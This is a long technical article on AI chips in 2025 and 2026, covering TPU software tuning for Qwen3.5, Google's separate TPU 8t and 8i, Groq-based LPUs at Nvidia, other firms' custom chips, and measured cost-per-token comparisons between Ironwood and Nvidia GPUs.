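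Padding can waste memory too. The TPU software stored the key-value (KV) cache in tiles 128 numbers wide, and a model using FP8 with one key-value head per device filled only half of each tile. Engineers changed the layout so that successive tokens run along the 128-wide side, which doubled the usable cache. With 128 concurrent requests, throughput rose 16.5%, and the median wait for the first token fell 95% because requests no longer queued for memory. At low load, each token took about 3% longer.

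### Running Qwen3.5 on Ironwood

In 2026 Google set out to run other companies' open models well on Ironwood. It began with a version of Qwen3.5 that has 397 billion weights, 512 experts per layer and Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. The work involved no new circuits, but Ibarra and colleagues say it took hundreds of engineering hours.

Some of the largest gains came from storing the recurrent states more efficiently. The software had reserved a state slot for every block of cache memory, though each request needs only about one slot. Fixing this freed about 76 gibibytes of HBM and left 71% more room for stored attention data. Throughput rose 18% with 64 simultaneous requests, each with a 1,000-token prompt and an 8,000-token answer. Storing the states in BF16 while still computing in 32 bits raised throughput by 15% at 512 requests.

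Expert routing needed different work because tokens reach the experts in uneven groups, while the arrays need regular blocks. Engineers moved the gathering of each expert's tokens to the SparseCore, a part of the chip that Google first built for recommendation models, so that the main cores could keep multiplying matrices. Rewriting that code then raised throughput by 12% on prompts of 8,000 tokens.

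A smaller gain came from algebra. The vector unit used to finish updating the state before the matrix unit could multiply it by the query. If the update adds kΔᵀ to the faded state S, where Δ is the scaled error, then

(S + kΔᵀ)ᵀq = Sᵀq + Δ(kᵀq)

The matrix unit can compute Sᵀq straight away, and the last term is only a short list of numbers multiplied by a single number. This raised throughput by 3% to 4%.

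These percentages come from the engineers' own notes on each change. The engineers measured the changes at different loads, so multiplying the percentages together would not give the total gain. Some changes helped at one load and hurt at another, such as one that raised throughput by 9.2% with four requests but cut it by 5.3% with eight.

New architectures take engineering work on GPUs too. The Qwen team wrote its own GPU software for Gated DeltaNet, which runs two to three times as fast as the previous version in the forward pass and about twice as fast in the backward pass used in training. Model developers write the Nvidia version themselves because they need it for training, but anyone who wants to run the model on a TPU has to wait for someone to repeat the work. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a model with convenient shapes takes weeks to get running well on TPUs, while one that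 suits the array poorly needs new low-level software just to reach parity. They expect Google to start with the models that fit, however popular the others are.

### Models built to fit chips

Some changes inside transformers were made to accommodate existing chips. Kimi says it chose K3's number formats for "broad hardware compatibility". K3 also halves the width of the data sent to its experts, which halves the traffic between chips. Its training method gives every chip equal groups of tokens.

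The clearest case is in K3's recurrent layers, where the developers changed the model's mathematics so that a GPU could run it faster. The method of handling 16 tokens at a time divides by the accumulated fading, so it fails if a row of the matrix has faded to almost nothing. In an earlier model, a single token could fade a row that far. In K3, no token can shrink a row below e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of its previous size, and codepointer traces this limit to the software for the GPU's matrix units. The arithmetic is consistent with that explanation, since sixteen such steps multiply to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, which BF16 can represent, while 32 steps would be far out of range.

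Model developers also try to influence chip design. In its report, DeepSeek advises chip makers to stop adding link speed beyond the balance point of 6,144 operations per byte, and to leave enough spare power for a chip to compute, read memory and send data at once.

Most open models come from developers who train on GPUs, so the models' shapes tend to suit GPUs. Google can choose Gemini's head widths to suit its own arrays, but it can't choose gpt-oss's. This is a small example of Hooker's hardware lottery. The choice between heads of 64 and 128 numbers makes almost no difference to speed on a GPU, but on a TPU it can halve the speed of the matrix products involved.

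### Which parts of a chip can be fixed

On one reading of this record, model architectures are stable enough for hardware specialised around matrix units, the HBM that feeds them and the links between chips. Moonshot's engineers turned a recurrent update into matrix products, and Ironwood, whose block diagram dates from 2017, runs Gated DeltaNet. Mixture of experts and long contexts have made memory and links more important without making matrix units less useful.

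On the other reading, the details of model designs change faster than anyone can design a chip. Gated DeltaNet appeared in 2024, when many of the chips that went into service in 2026 were already being designed, and DeepSeek took about three months to replace its attention mechanism. The risk is to the hardware around the matrix units, such as circuits built for one activation function, a fixed order of operations or one way of looking back at earlier tokens. Chips with fixed weights, like Taalas's, are the most exposed.

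I find the two readings compatible, because they describe different parts of the chip.

The harder decisions are the ones a designer must fix in advance, such as the width of the array and the shortest number format. These have to suit models that nobody has trained yet, and a guess can be far off, as shown by the range of attention head sizes, from 64 to 512 numbers, and the move to FP4.

Keeping some flexibility seems to take up little of a chip. The SparseCores use about 5% of a TPU's area and power, and they took over routing in mixture-of-experts models, a job Google did not design them for. In terms of the break-even condition, giving up that share of the chip greatly reduces the chance that a new kind of layer makes it useless.

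## 2025 and 2026: separate chips for training and inference

Chip designers can be fairly sure that in three years companies will still have to train models, process prompts and generate answers, even though they can't know which kinds of layer those models will use. In 2025 and 2026 several companies began designing chips around these jobs. Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs in April 2026, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Nvidia put into production a chip meant mainly for decode, the step that generates answers.

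### Why decode became the larger job

The earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model on Ironwood shows how reasoning models shift work from prefill to decode. At its peak speed, the chip processes an 8,000-token prompt in about 0.24 seconds. With about 100 users it writes 3,600 tokens per second in total, so a 200-token answer takes 0.06 seconds of chip time, and prefill is about 80% of the work. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If it writes 8,000 tokens for the same prompt, they take 2.2 seconds, and decode becomes 90% of the work. Real systems are slower than this in both phases, but longer answers still shift the balance towards decode.

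Slow decode is also a bigger problem for agents. An agent carries out a task through many calls to a model, and each call usually has to wait for the one before it. Fifty calls of 1,000 tokens each would take about 24 minutes at 35 tokens per second and about a minute at 750.

Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the company began planning for separate training and inference chips several years before the launch. A single chip for both jobs would include circuits that one of them leaves idle. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Google's engineers objected to such circuits because they take up area and part of the power budget.

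Google had made separate chips for training and inference before the 8t and 8i, so the Tom's Hardware headline *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* is only partly right. The first TPU ran only inference, and around 2020 Google made an inference chip, TPU v4i, alongside the training chip TPU v4. But v4i was essentially half of a v4, with one core instead of two and about half the memory bandwidth, so the two had the same balance between arithmetic and memory, while the 8t and 8i differ in that balance.

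### TPU 8t and TPU 8i

The table lists Ironwood's figures alongside those for the new chips from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). Google says its FP4 circuits double the speed of the matrix units, so the table's FP8 rates are calculated as half the published FP4 rates.

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Training and inference | Large-scale pre-training | Sampling, serving and reasoning |
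| Peak FP4 (trillion operations/s) | No FP4 circuits | 12,600 | 10,100 |
| Peak FP8 (trillion operations/s) | 4,614 | about 6,300 | about 5,050 |
| HBM capacity | 206 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 7,300 | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| FP8 operations per byte at peak | 632 | 965 | 587 |
| On-chip SRAM | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Helper unit | SparseCore | SparseCore | Collectives Acceleration Engine |
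| Network between chips | 3D torus | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Chips per pod | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152 |

The ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth changed more from Ironwood to the training chip, the 8t, than to the inference chip, the 8i. With one byte per weight, the 8t needs about 480 tokens per pass to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with 316 for Ironwood and about 290 for the 8i. The 8t has less memory bandwidth than Ironwood, but this does little harm in training, where batches are large.

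Memory matters more in decode. Once the 70-billion-weight model is loaded, the 8i has room for about 165 conversations of 8,192 tokens, compared with about 100 on Ironwood. With its memory full, it generates about 4,900 tokens per second, a third more than Ironwood. Google claims 80% better performance per dollar on large mixture-of-experts models with tight time limits. Memory and FP8 arithmetic alone can't account for that gain, since the arithmetic is only 9% faster. The rest would have to come from FP4, on-chip memory, the network or a lower price per unit of hardware.

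The 8i has three times as much SRAM as Ironwood. Vahdat writes that Google chose the amount to suit the KV caches of reasoning models, and that it keeps a model's "active working set entirely on-chip". That working set can't include the whole cache of a long conversation. At 160 kilobytes per token, the chip's 384 megabytes hold about 2,400 tokens of one conversation with the 70-billion-weight model. Sixty-four chips together have 25 gigabytes, less than the 29 gigabytes that Kimi K3 needs for one user with a million tokens of context. Gupta and Mugazambi make the more modest claim that a larger part of the cache fits on the chip, which reduces waiting.

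### Exchanges between chips

Mixture-of-experts models rely heavily on collectives, operations in which a whole group of chips combines or swaps data. On Ironwood, four SparseCores handle much of this work. The 8t keeps SparseCores, which Google still needs for recommendation models, but the 8i replaces them with one Collectives Acceleration Engine.

This engine sits on a separate piece of silicon next to the network links. According to ServeTheHome, it combines numbers as they arrive, so they don't have to go to the main processor or through HBM. Google says this cuts the on-chip delay of a collective by up to a factor of five. xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* notes that Nvidia has long had hardware for collectives, though it's unclear how many customers use it. Google's own teams are the main users of TPUs, so they can adapt their software to the engine more easily than a typical developer.

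The change costs some flexibility. The code that gathers each expert's tokens on Ironwood's SparseCores will presumably need another home on the 8i.

The 8i also has twice Ironwood's link bandwidth, at 1,200 gigabytes per second in each direction. That is about 4,200 FP8 operations per byte sent, well below DeepSeek's balance point of 6,144, which Ironwood exceeds.

### Boardfly

Bandwidth doesn't help a small message that has to pass through many chips on its way. In a torus, a message moves from neighbour to neighbour, and each move is one hop. The farthest chip in a ring is halfway round, so in a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips the longest path is

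8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops

This works for training methods in which each chip mostly exchanges data with its neighbours. It is poorly suited to mixture-of-experts inference, where a token may need an expert anywhere in the pod and the next step often has to wait for the last message to arrive.

Boardfly, a variant of the "dragonfly" networks used in supercomputers, adds shortcuts between chips. Each board holds four chips. Copper cables connect every board directly to the other seven in its group, and optical switches connect 36 groups into a pod. Google says any two of 1,024 chips are at most seven hops apart. One route that would fit this count takes up to three hops to reach the chip with the right optical link (across the board, over a copper cable, and across the second board), one hop to the other group, and up to three more there.

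The 56% cut, from 16 hops to seven, applies to the worst case. An average path in that torus is about eight hops, so the cut is smaller for a typical message. Google claims that latency improves by up to 50% for programs that communicate a lot.

Boardfly has a drawback too. Each board has 16 external links, and Google uses 11 of them inside the group. If that count is per board, a group has 40 left, barely enough for one direct link to each of the other 35 groups. Two groups exchanging a lot of data would have to send some of it through others. A torus also costs less to extend to thousands of chips, and Google kept it for the 8t. Another network, Virgo, can connect over 134,000 8t chips.

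### What 121 exaflops means

In FP8, an 8t pod would reach about 60 exaflops (60 × 10¹⁸ operations per second), 1.4 times as much as an Ironwood pod, which reaches 42.5. Google says the 8t pod has nearly three times the computing performance of an Ironwood pod, but that compares 121 exaflops in FP4 with Ironwood's 42.5 in FP8.

The FP4 figure is useful to a developer whose model trains well in FP4, but much of a training run needs longer number formats. Ibarra and colleagues confirm that Ironwood has no native FP4 arithmetic, so it has no equivalent figure. Google claims that the 8t gives up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar and that both new chips do up to twice as much work per watt as Ironwood.

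### Two more systems in November

On 9 November 2026 Google added the TPU 8i Max and the TPU 8tx, neither of which needed a new processor design. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* describes the 8i Max as two 8i chips in one package. Based on Google's statement that everything doubles, the outlet calculates that the 8i Max would perform about 20,200 trillion FP4 operations per second and have 768 megabytes of SRAM and 17,200 gigabytes per second of HBM bandwidth. Nvidia's Rubin GPU is rated at 50,000 trillion FP4 operations per second and 22,000 gigabytes per second, so the 8i Max comes much closer to it in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed.

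Doubling everything leaves the ratio of arithmetic to memory unchanged, but a model with a long context needs half as many packages, and Google can fit twice the silicon in a rack. Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*, connects the design to Gemini's context window of a million tokens, or about 1,500 pages of text.

The 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t, the training chip, but Google sells it mainly for inference. It has AMD host processors instead of Google's own Arm-based Axion, a Boardfly network, and a secure hardware area that isolates a customer's data and model weights while the chip processes them. Google aims it at governments and regulated companies. Google announced it and the 8i Max in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026), but gave no prices or delivery dates. In November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page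 still listed all four systems as "coming soon".

### Keeping the weights in SRAM

Google's inference chip still reads model weights from HBM. Groq, founded by the former TPU engineer Jonathan Ross, and Cerebras keep them in SRAM on the chip, as Graphcore had done. This generates a single user's answer very quickly, but SRAM takes up so much silicon that each chip holds little data.

Groq's language processing unit (LPU), as described in *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026), consists of vertical strips that each do one thing, such as store data, multiply matrices or rearrange numbers. Data moves sideways from strip to strip while instructions travel up through each strip. The chip has no caches or HBM, so every read takes a known number of clock cycles. The compiler can therefore schedule each operation to the exact cycle, and no part of the chip waits for late data.

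The latest version, Groq 3, has 500 megabytes of SRAM and does 1,200 trillion FP8 operations per second, about a quarter of Ironwood's rate. But NVIDIA gives its SRAM bandwidth as 150,000 gigabytes per second, about 20 times the bandwidth of Ironwood's HBM. An LPU can read its whole memory in 3.3 microseconds. A 31-billion-weight model at one byte per weight fills 62 LPUs. If they worked one after another, reading the weights for one token would take 0.2 milliseconds, which allows about 4,800 tokens per second for one user. A Rubin GPU needs 1.4 milliseconds for the same reads and could reach about 700 tokens per second. Splitting each layer over several chips, or guessing tokens ahead, raises both speeds.

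Cerebras avoids some of the traffic between chips by keeping each silicon wafer whole instead of cutting it up. Its third-generation wafer, from 2024, has 44 gigabytes of SRAM. The next table shows how many devices it takes to hold the weights alone.

| Model | Size of weights | Groq 3 LPUs | Cerebras wafers | Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, 8 bits | 31 GB | 62 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B, 8 bits | 70 GB | 140 | 2 | 1 |
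| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 4 bits | 800 GB | 1,600 | 19 | 3 |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 2,800 | 32 | 5 |

The memory left after loading a model's weights must hold the users' KV caches. Nvidia sells the LPU in racks of 256 chips, with 128 gigabytes of memory in total. Loading the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 leaves 58 gigabytes, enough for about 44 conversations of 8,192 tokens. One Ironwood chip with the same model loaded has room for about 100.

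This limits total output. In a test by Artificial Analysis, one user received about 3,400 tokens per second from an LPX rack running the 31-billion-weight Gemma. If all 44 Llama users got that speed, which is a generous assumption because Llama is more than twice as large, the rack would produce about 150,000 tokens per second, or 580 per LPU. Ironwood's calculated rate is about 3,600 per chip. An LPU therefore produces about one-sixth as many tokens per second as an Ironwood, but each user gets an answer roughly 100 times as fast. The gap in output per dollar is probably smaller, because an LPU has no HBM and should be much cheaper to make. Patel and colleagues still conclude that LPUs on their own are uneconomical for serving tokens at scale, though customers may pay a large premium for speed.

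### What Nvidia did with Groq's technology

In December 2025 Nvidia paid Groq $20 billion for a licence to its technology and hired most of its staff, including Ross. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* (2026) describes the licence as non-exclusive. Patel and colleagues argue that the deal worked almost like an acquisition but avoided an antitrust review that Nvidia would probably have failed. Groq still exists, and *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) reports that it now plans to install Nvidia's racks, which are built on Groq's design. Former Groq engineers allege that the board kept billions from other shareholders.

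Nvidia presented the rack, Groq 3 LPX, in March 2026 and had it in full production by August. It moved this quickly because Groq had already designed the chip without Nvidia's involvement. Groq's second-generation LPU never became a product because its links couldn't reach their planned speed. Samsung makes the LPU in the rack on a 4-nanometre process, and Nvidia can sell it without giving up any of its scarce HBM or its capacity at TSMC, which makes its GPUs.

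Nvidia combines LPUs with GPUs to get around the memory problem. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* describes the simplest arrangement, in which Rubin GPUs handle prefill and LPUs handle decode. Patel and colleagues describe a finer division within decode. Attention has to read a KV cache that is different for every user and keeps growing, so it stays on GPUs, which have plenty of memory. The feed-forward part depends only on the tokens passing through, and its weights never change, so it suits the LPU's fixed schedule. Moving the feed-forward weights off the GPUs frees HBM for more users, and each expert gets more tokens per pass.

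This arrangement creates a lot of traffic between the chips, because every token has to go from GPU to LPU and back in every layer. A model with 93 layers, such as Kimi K3, needs 186 crossings per token, so at 1,000 tokens per second each crossing can take at most 5.4 microseconds, even if the arithmetic took no time. The software makes up for some of the delay by splitting users into groups, so that one group's tokens are on the GPUs while another's are on the LPUs. This keeps the chips busy but doesn't make any one user's tokens arrive sooner.

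Another option is to run speculative decoding with the small guessing model on the LPUs and the main model on the GPUs. Patel and colleagues put the usual gain at 1.5 to 2 tokens per step. Guessing models need their own KV cache and take up tens of gigabytes, so the racks include ordinary DDR5 memory that the LPUs can access.

The number of chips needed for the frontier models in the table remains a problem however Nvidia divides the work, because the experts hold most of the weights. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia didn't address models with trillions of weights in its August presentation. A later LPU, planned for Nvidia's Feynman generation of GPUs, would add DRAM stacked on the processor, which should hold more with a small loss of speed.

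Nvidia does not expect LPUs to replace GPUs. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said he would give about a quarter of the data-centre space for coding applications to Groq chips, according to the Chinese news service 财联社 (Cailian Press), in *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026). Cailian Press reports that its rival AMD will similarly combine its own rack systems with Cerebras chips, which also power an OpenAI mode advertised at 750 tokens per second.

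### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI

Microsoft announced Maia 200 in January 2026 as an inference chip and said it was already running in a data centre near Des Moines, Iowa. It peaks at just over 10,000 trillion FP4 operations per second and has 216 gigabytes of HBM, which runs at about 7,000 gigabytes per second, and 272 megabytes of SRAM. Its peak speed nearly matches the 8i's, but a workload must do about 1,400 FP4 operations per byte transferred from HBM to reach it, compared with about 1,170 on the 8i and 1,930 on the 8t. Microsoft also uses Maia 200 to generate training data for new models.

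Amazon has moved towards a single chip for both jobs. It started with separate lines, Inferentia for inference and Trainium for training, but it markets Trainium3, available to rent since December 2025, for both. Although it is named for training, Trainium3 has more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than either of Google's new TPUs. It does 2,520 trillion FP8 operations per second and reads about 4,900 gigabytes per second, or roughly 510 operations per byte.

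Meta built its first chips, called MTIA, to run the recommendation models behind its feeds and advertisements. In March 2026 it announced four more. The first, MTIA 300, was already in production for training recommendation models. The other three are mainly for running generative models, and the MTIA 450 and 500 are due in data centres in 2027. Meta planned to raise memory bandwidth with each of these three chips, which fits a shift towards decode.

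OpenAI and Broadcom, a chip company that also helps develop Google's TPUs, announced in October 2025 that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI. They planned to install the first racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. Press reports described the first chip as an inference chip, but the announcement included no specifications.

### Specialising by phase

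None of these chips depends on one kind of model layer. Designers have kept the matrix units and varied the memory bandwidth per operation, the amount of SRAM and the network topology. Even the LPU, the most specialised of them, runs any matrix product that fits in its memory.

Vahdat writes that both the 8t and the 8i "can run various workloads", and their specifications support this. By the earlier calculation, an 8t could write about 3,400 tokens per second with the 70-billion-weight model, roughly two-thirds of the 8i's rate. An 8i used for training has four-fifths of the 8t's arithmetic speed, although it comes in pods of 1,152 chips instead of 9,600. A company that bought the wrong mix would lose some efficiency, whereas a transformer-only chip could lose nearly all its value if models changed. The loss of efficiency can be small, as shown by the 8tx, a training chip that Google sells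 for inference.

Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and is then trained to favour the good ones, so much of the work is decode. Google recommends the 8i for this kind of training.

Designing a chip for one phase is risky because the balance between phases can change faster than a chip can be built. In September 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a GPU for prefill that used cheap graphics memory instead of HBM because prefill needs little memory bandwidth. Six months later it was absent from Nvidia's main conference. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia never formally cancelled it, but that company representatives said they were focusing on using LPUs to speed up decode.

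## 2025 and 2026: measured cost and speed of custom inference chips

A company that serves a language model pays for chips by the hour and earns money by the token, so it can't work out which chip is cheapest from peak rates and memory sizes alone. In September 2026 SemiAnalysis published third-party inference tests of Ironwood against Nvidia's GPUs. Ironwood was cheaper per token at most speeds, mainly because it costs less per hour.

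### How the tests work

In an inference test, the tester fixes the model, the number format and the length of prompts and answers, then sends requests from a set number of simulated users and raises that number step by step. Artificial Analysis' *System & Hardware Benchmarking Methodology* describes a typical procedure, in which the tester sends 1,000-token prompts that each call for a 1,000-token reply, and replaces every finished request with a new one. The tester holds each load for three minutes and adds users until total output stops rising.

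Each load gives a pair of numbers, the chip's total throughput and its interactivity, meaning the tokens per second that one user receives. Together they form a curve, and one system can look very different at its two ends. In November 2026 MLCommons, the group that runs the MLPerf benchmarks, published results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) picks out two of them:

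| Requests at once | Tokens/s in total | Tokens/s per user | 90% of first tokens arrive within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

At any point on the curve, throughput converts into a cost:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

A chip that costs $1.21 an hour and processes 9,364 tokens per second handles 33.7 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost 3.6 cents. NVIDIA uses the same formula, but testers use different inputs.

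Sources differ in which tokens they count. SemiAnalysis usually counts prompt tokens together with answer tokens. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, eight-ninths of the tokens are prompt tokens, which are cheap to process. Dividing the whole cost by the answer tokens alone would make every cost per token nine times as high.

Testers also choose between rental prices and the cost of ownership, which spreads the purchase price over the chip's life and adds power and running costs. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* separates a TPU's internal cost of ownership, which is what Google pays to own and run it, from the external cost, which is what a customer pays, including Google's margin.

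A chip with a lower hourly cost can still produce more expensive tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* puts AMD's MI325X GPU at $1.10 an hour and Nvidia's B200 at $1.73. But at 37 tokens per second per user, the B200 is fast enough that its tokens cost 7.3 cents per million, compared with 17.9 cents for the MI325X.

### Ironwood against Nvidia's Blackwell chips

SemiAnalysis runs an open-source benchmark called InferenceX. In February, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) compared Nvidia's GPUs with AMD's in *InferenceX v2* and promised results for Ironwood and Amazon's Trainium3 later in the year. Ibarra and colleagues published the Ironwood results in September, in the article that also describes how Google adapted its software to Qwen3.5.

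Every chip ran the 397-billion-weight Qwen3.5 in FP8, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Each chip handled both prefill and decode, and none used speculative decoding. The comparison chips were Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, and its successor, the B300. The costs assume that a large AI company buys the chips outright. The table's costs at 20 tokens per second come from applying the formula to the published throughput and the hourly costs derived below.

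| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens/s per chip, at 20 tokens/s per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Cost per million tokens, at 20 tokens/s per user | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens/s per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Average wait for the first token, with 256 requests at once | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

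At 20 tokens per second, Ironwood delivered 50.4% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96.0% more than the B300. The article's headline of "up to 50% better performance per dollar" is based on these figures. Ironwood's lead over the B200 was 23% at 100 tokens per second. It was 8% at a 20-second response time, and at about 30 seconds the B200 was cheaper.

The similar throughput is unsurprising because the two chips have similar specifications. The B200 peaks at about 4,500 trillion FP8 operations per second and reads 8,000 gigabytes per second from memory, while Ironwood peaks at 4,614 trillion and reads 7,300 gigabytes per second. The B300 adds memory and faster FP4 arithmetic, but neither does much to raise throughput in an FP8 test. It costs more per hour than the B200 for almost the same throughput, so the 96% lead partly results from the choice of FP8.

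### Speed and price

The published ratios are enough to work out the hourly costs. The advantage in tokens per dollar is the ratio of throughputs multiplied by the ratio of hourly costs. Ibarra and colleagues put Google's internal cost at $1.03 per chip-hour and say that, at this cost, Ironwood delivers 76.7% more tokens per dollar than the B200. Therefore

1.767 = (9,364 ÷ 8,903) × (B200 cost ÷ $1.03)

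and the B200 costs $1.73 an hour. The same sum with the 130.2% advantage over the B300 gives $2.26. Both results match the hourly costs on SemiAnalysis's own site. For an outside buyer, Ironwood's advantage over the B200 falls from 76.7% to 50.4%, so its hourly cost must be $1.03 × 1.767 ÷ 1.504, or $1.21.

At 20 tokens per second, the two parts of Ironwood's advantage are:

| Compared with | Higher throughput | Lower hourly cost | Tokens per dollar |
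|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 1.05× | 1.43× | 1.50× |
| B300 | 1.05× | 1.87× | 1.96× |

At higher speeds Ironwood loses its small lead in throughput. Calculated from the costs at 100 tokens per second, throughput per chip was about 1,860 tokens per second for Ironwood, 2,160 for the B200 and 2,270 for the B300. Ironwood was 14% slower than the B200 but 18% cheaper per token. At the 20-second response time it was about 24% slower. Ibarra and colleagues acknowledge that the TPU trails Nvidia's GPUs in raw speed over most of the range.

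### What Nvidia's margin contributes

An hour on a B200 costs 43% more than an hour on an Ironwood, which has nearly the same specifications, and Nvidia's profit explains a large part of the difference. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75% for its 2025 financial year, so only a quarter of its revenue went on making its products. Google also pays a supplier, Broadcom, but SemiAnalysis argued in an earlier analysis of the TPU v5e that Broadcom's margin is lower.

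If between half and two-thirds of the B200's $1.73 an hour pays for Nvidia's hardware, with the rest going on other equipment, power and running costs, and Nvidia's margin on that hardware is 75%, the margin accounts for between $0.65 and $0.87 an hour. Without it, a B200 would cost between $0.87 and $1.08, about the same as Google's internal cost for Ironwood. This estimate is rough, because the hardware share is an assumption and the margin is a company-wide average, but it suggests that the two chips cost about the same to build and run. Ironwood's advantage in this test would then come mostly from Google not paying Nvidia's margin.

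Buyers can also negotiate Nvidia's profit down. In November 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its whole Nvidia fleet before deploying a single TPU, because it could credibly threaten to switch. A 30% discount would cut the B200's hourly cost to $1.21, the same as Ironwood's. The cheaper chip per token would then depend on speed, with Ironwood 5% cheaper at 20 tokens per second and the B200 14% cheaper at 100.

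Google could charge a little less, but its internal and external costs differ by only 18 cents an hour, so a larger cut would mean selling at a loss. Nvidia has far more room to lower its price.

### Limits of the September test

The hourly costs are estimates from a model, and SemiAnalysis sells the full breakdown to subscribers. The result at low speeds would hold even if the estimates were off by a fairly large amount. At 20 tokens per second, Ironwood would have to cost $1.82 an hour, instead of $1.21, for the B200 to match it. The break-even cost is $1.48 at 100 tokens per second and only $1.31 at a 20-second response time.

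Google's engineers also made some changes to the Qwen3.5 software specifically for the benchmark's settings. One set of changes, aimed at runs with very few users, raised throughput by 13.3% with four simultaneous requests. The software was still in private beta in September, so ordinary customers could not have reproduced the results. A less suitable model would have done worse. For example, TPUs run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B inefficiently, according to Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*.

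Ironwood's highest throughput came with longer waits. With 256 simultaneous requests, its users waited 44% longer for a first token than the B200's users and more than twice as long as the B300's. A service with a strict limit on that delay would have to run Ironwood with fewer simultaneous users and would get fewer tokens per dollar than the headline figure.

The FP8 rule removed one of Nvidia's main advantages, because Ironwood has no FP4 circuits and Nvidia still leads when its GPUs run in FP4. Ibarra and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that FP4 makes the model's answers worse. That is reasonable for Qwen3.5, but developers now release some large models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4, with 4-bit weights from the start and intend them to run in FP4.

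Nvidia's advantage outside the FP8 rule is clearest on the B200. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, a page of current results, listed the B200 in mid-November at $0.044 per million tokens for the same model, prompt length and speed of 100 tokens per second. That is a fifth of its September cost at FP8 and about a quarter of Ironwood's September cost. FP4 can at most roughly double the speed, so the rest probably comes from better software and from speculative decoding, which the page uses where it is available. The B200's cost had fallen by 38% since 18 September. Ironwood's software has also improved, so comparing the B200's November figure with Ironwood's September figure is not fair. But two months of software work cut the B200's cost by more than the gap between the two chips in September.

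### The GB300 rack

Nvidia's strongest Blackwell system is the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs joined by fast links. Large operators run it with disaggregated serving, which puts prefill and decode on separate chips so that each can use the batch sizes that suit it. Google has served Gemini this way for years, but in September its software for outside customers could not yet do it well.

Ibarra and colleagues compared a disaggregated GB300 rack with Ironwoods that did both prefill and decode. Ironwood was competitive at short and long response times, but in the middle of the range the GB300 delivered about 30% more performance per dollar. This assumes Google's internal cost of $1.03 for Ironwood. For a customer paying $1.21, the GB300's lead would be about 50%.

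SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* lists the GB300 rack at $0.018 per million tokens in FP4 at 98 tokens per second per user, about a third of the B200's $0.052. This makes the rack look cheaper than it is because, according to a note on the page, SemiAnalysis divides by the number of prefill chips or decode chips in disaggregated systems, instead of all the chips. The page doesn't give the size of the effect.

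### Results on agents

In November SemiAnalysis published a second set of TPU results, this time on AgentX, a test that replays the work of coding agents. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes the test's sessions as long, with many turns, pauses between them and several sub-agents working in parallel. Each turn repeats the conversation so far, so a well-run system reuses stored attention data for most of its input instead of computing it again. About six months earlier, Jensen Huang had said on a podcast that makers of other chips weren't using InferenceX to show what their chips could do.

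Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, report results for four models, all based on the cost to outside customers:

| Model and format on Ironwood | Ironwood's tokens per dollar |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, FP8 | 1.2 to 2.7 times those of the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X in FP8; Nvidia's GPUs in FP4 still ahead |
| Qwen3.5, FP8 | Ahead of the GB300 in FP8 at every speed; about level with the GB300 in FP4 |
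| Kimi K3, 4-bit weights | 1.15 to 2.5 times those of the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X; competitive with the GB300 |
| Muse Spark Open (from Meta), 4-bit weights | Competitive, although Meta designed the model with GPUs in mind |

These results address some of the objections to the September test. In the Qwen3.5 result, the TPUs used disaggregated serving and overtook the GB300 in FP8. Two software firms outside Google, RadixArk and Inferact, submitted the Muse Spark and Kimi K3 results, although both work with Google on TPU software. The Kimi K3 result also shows that Ironwood can benefit from 4-bit weights without FP4 circuits.

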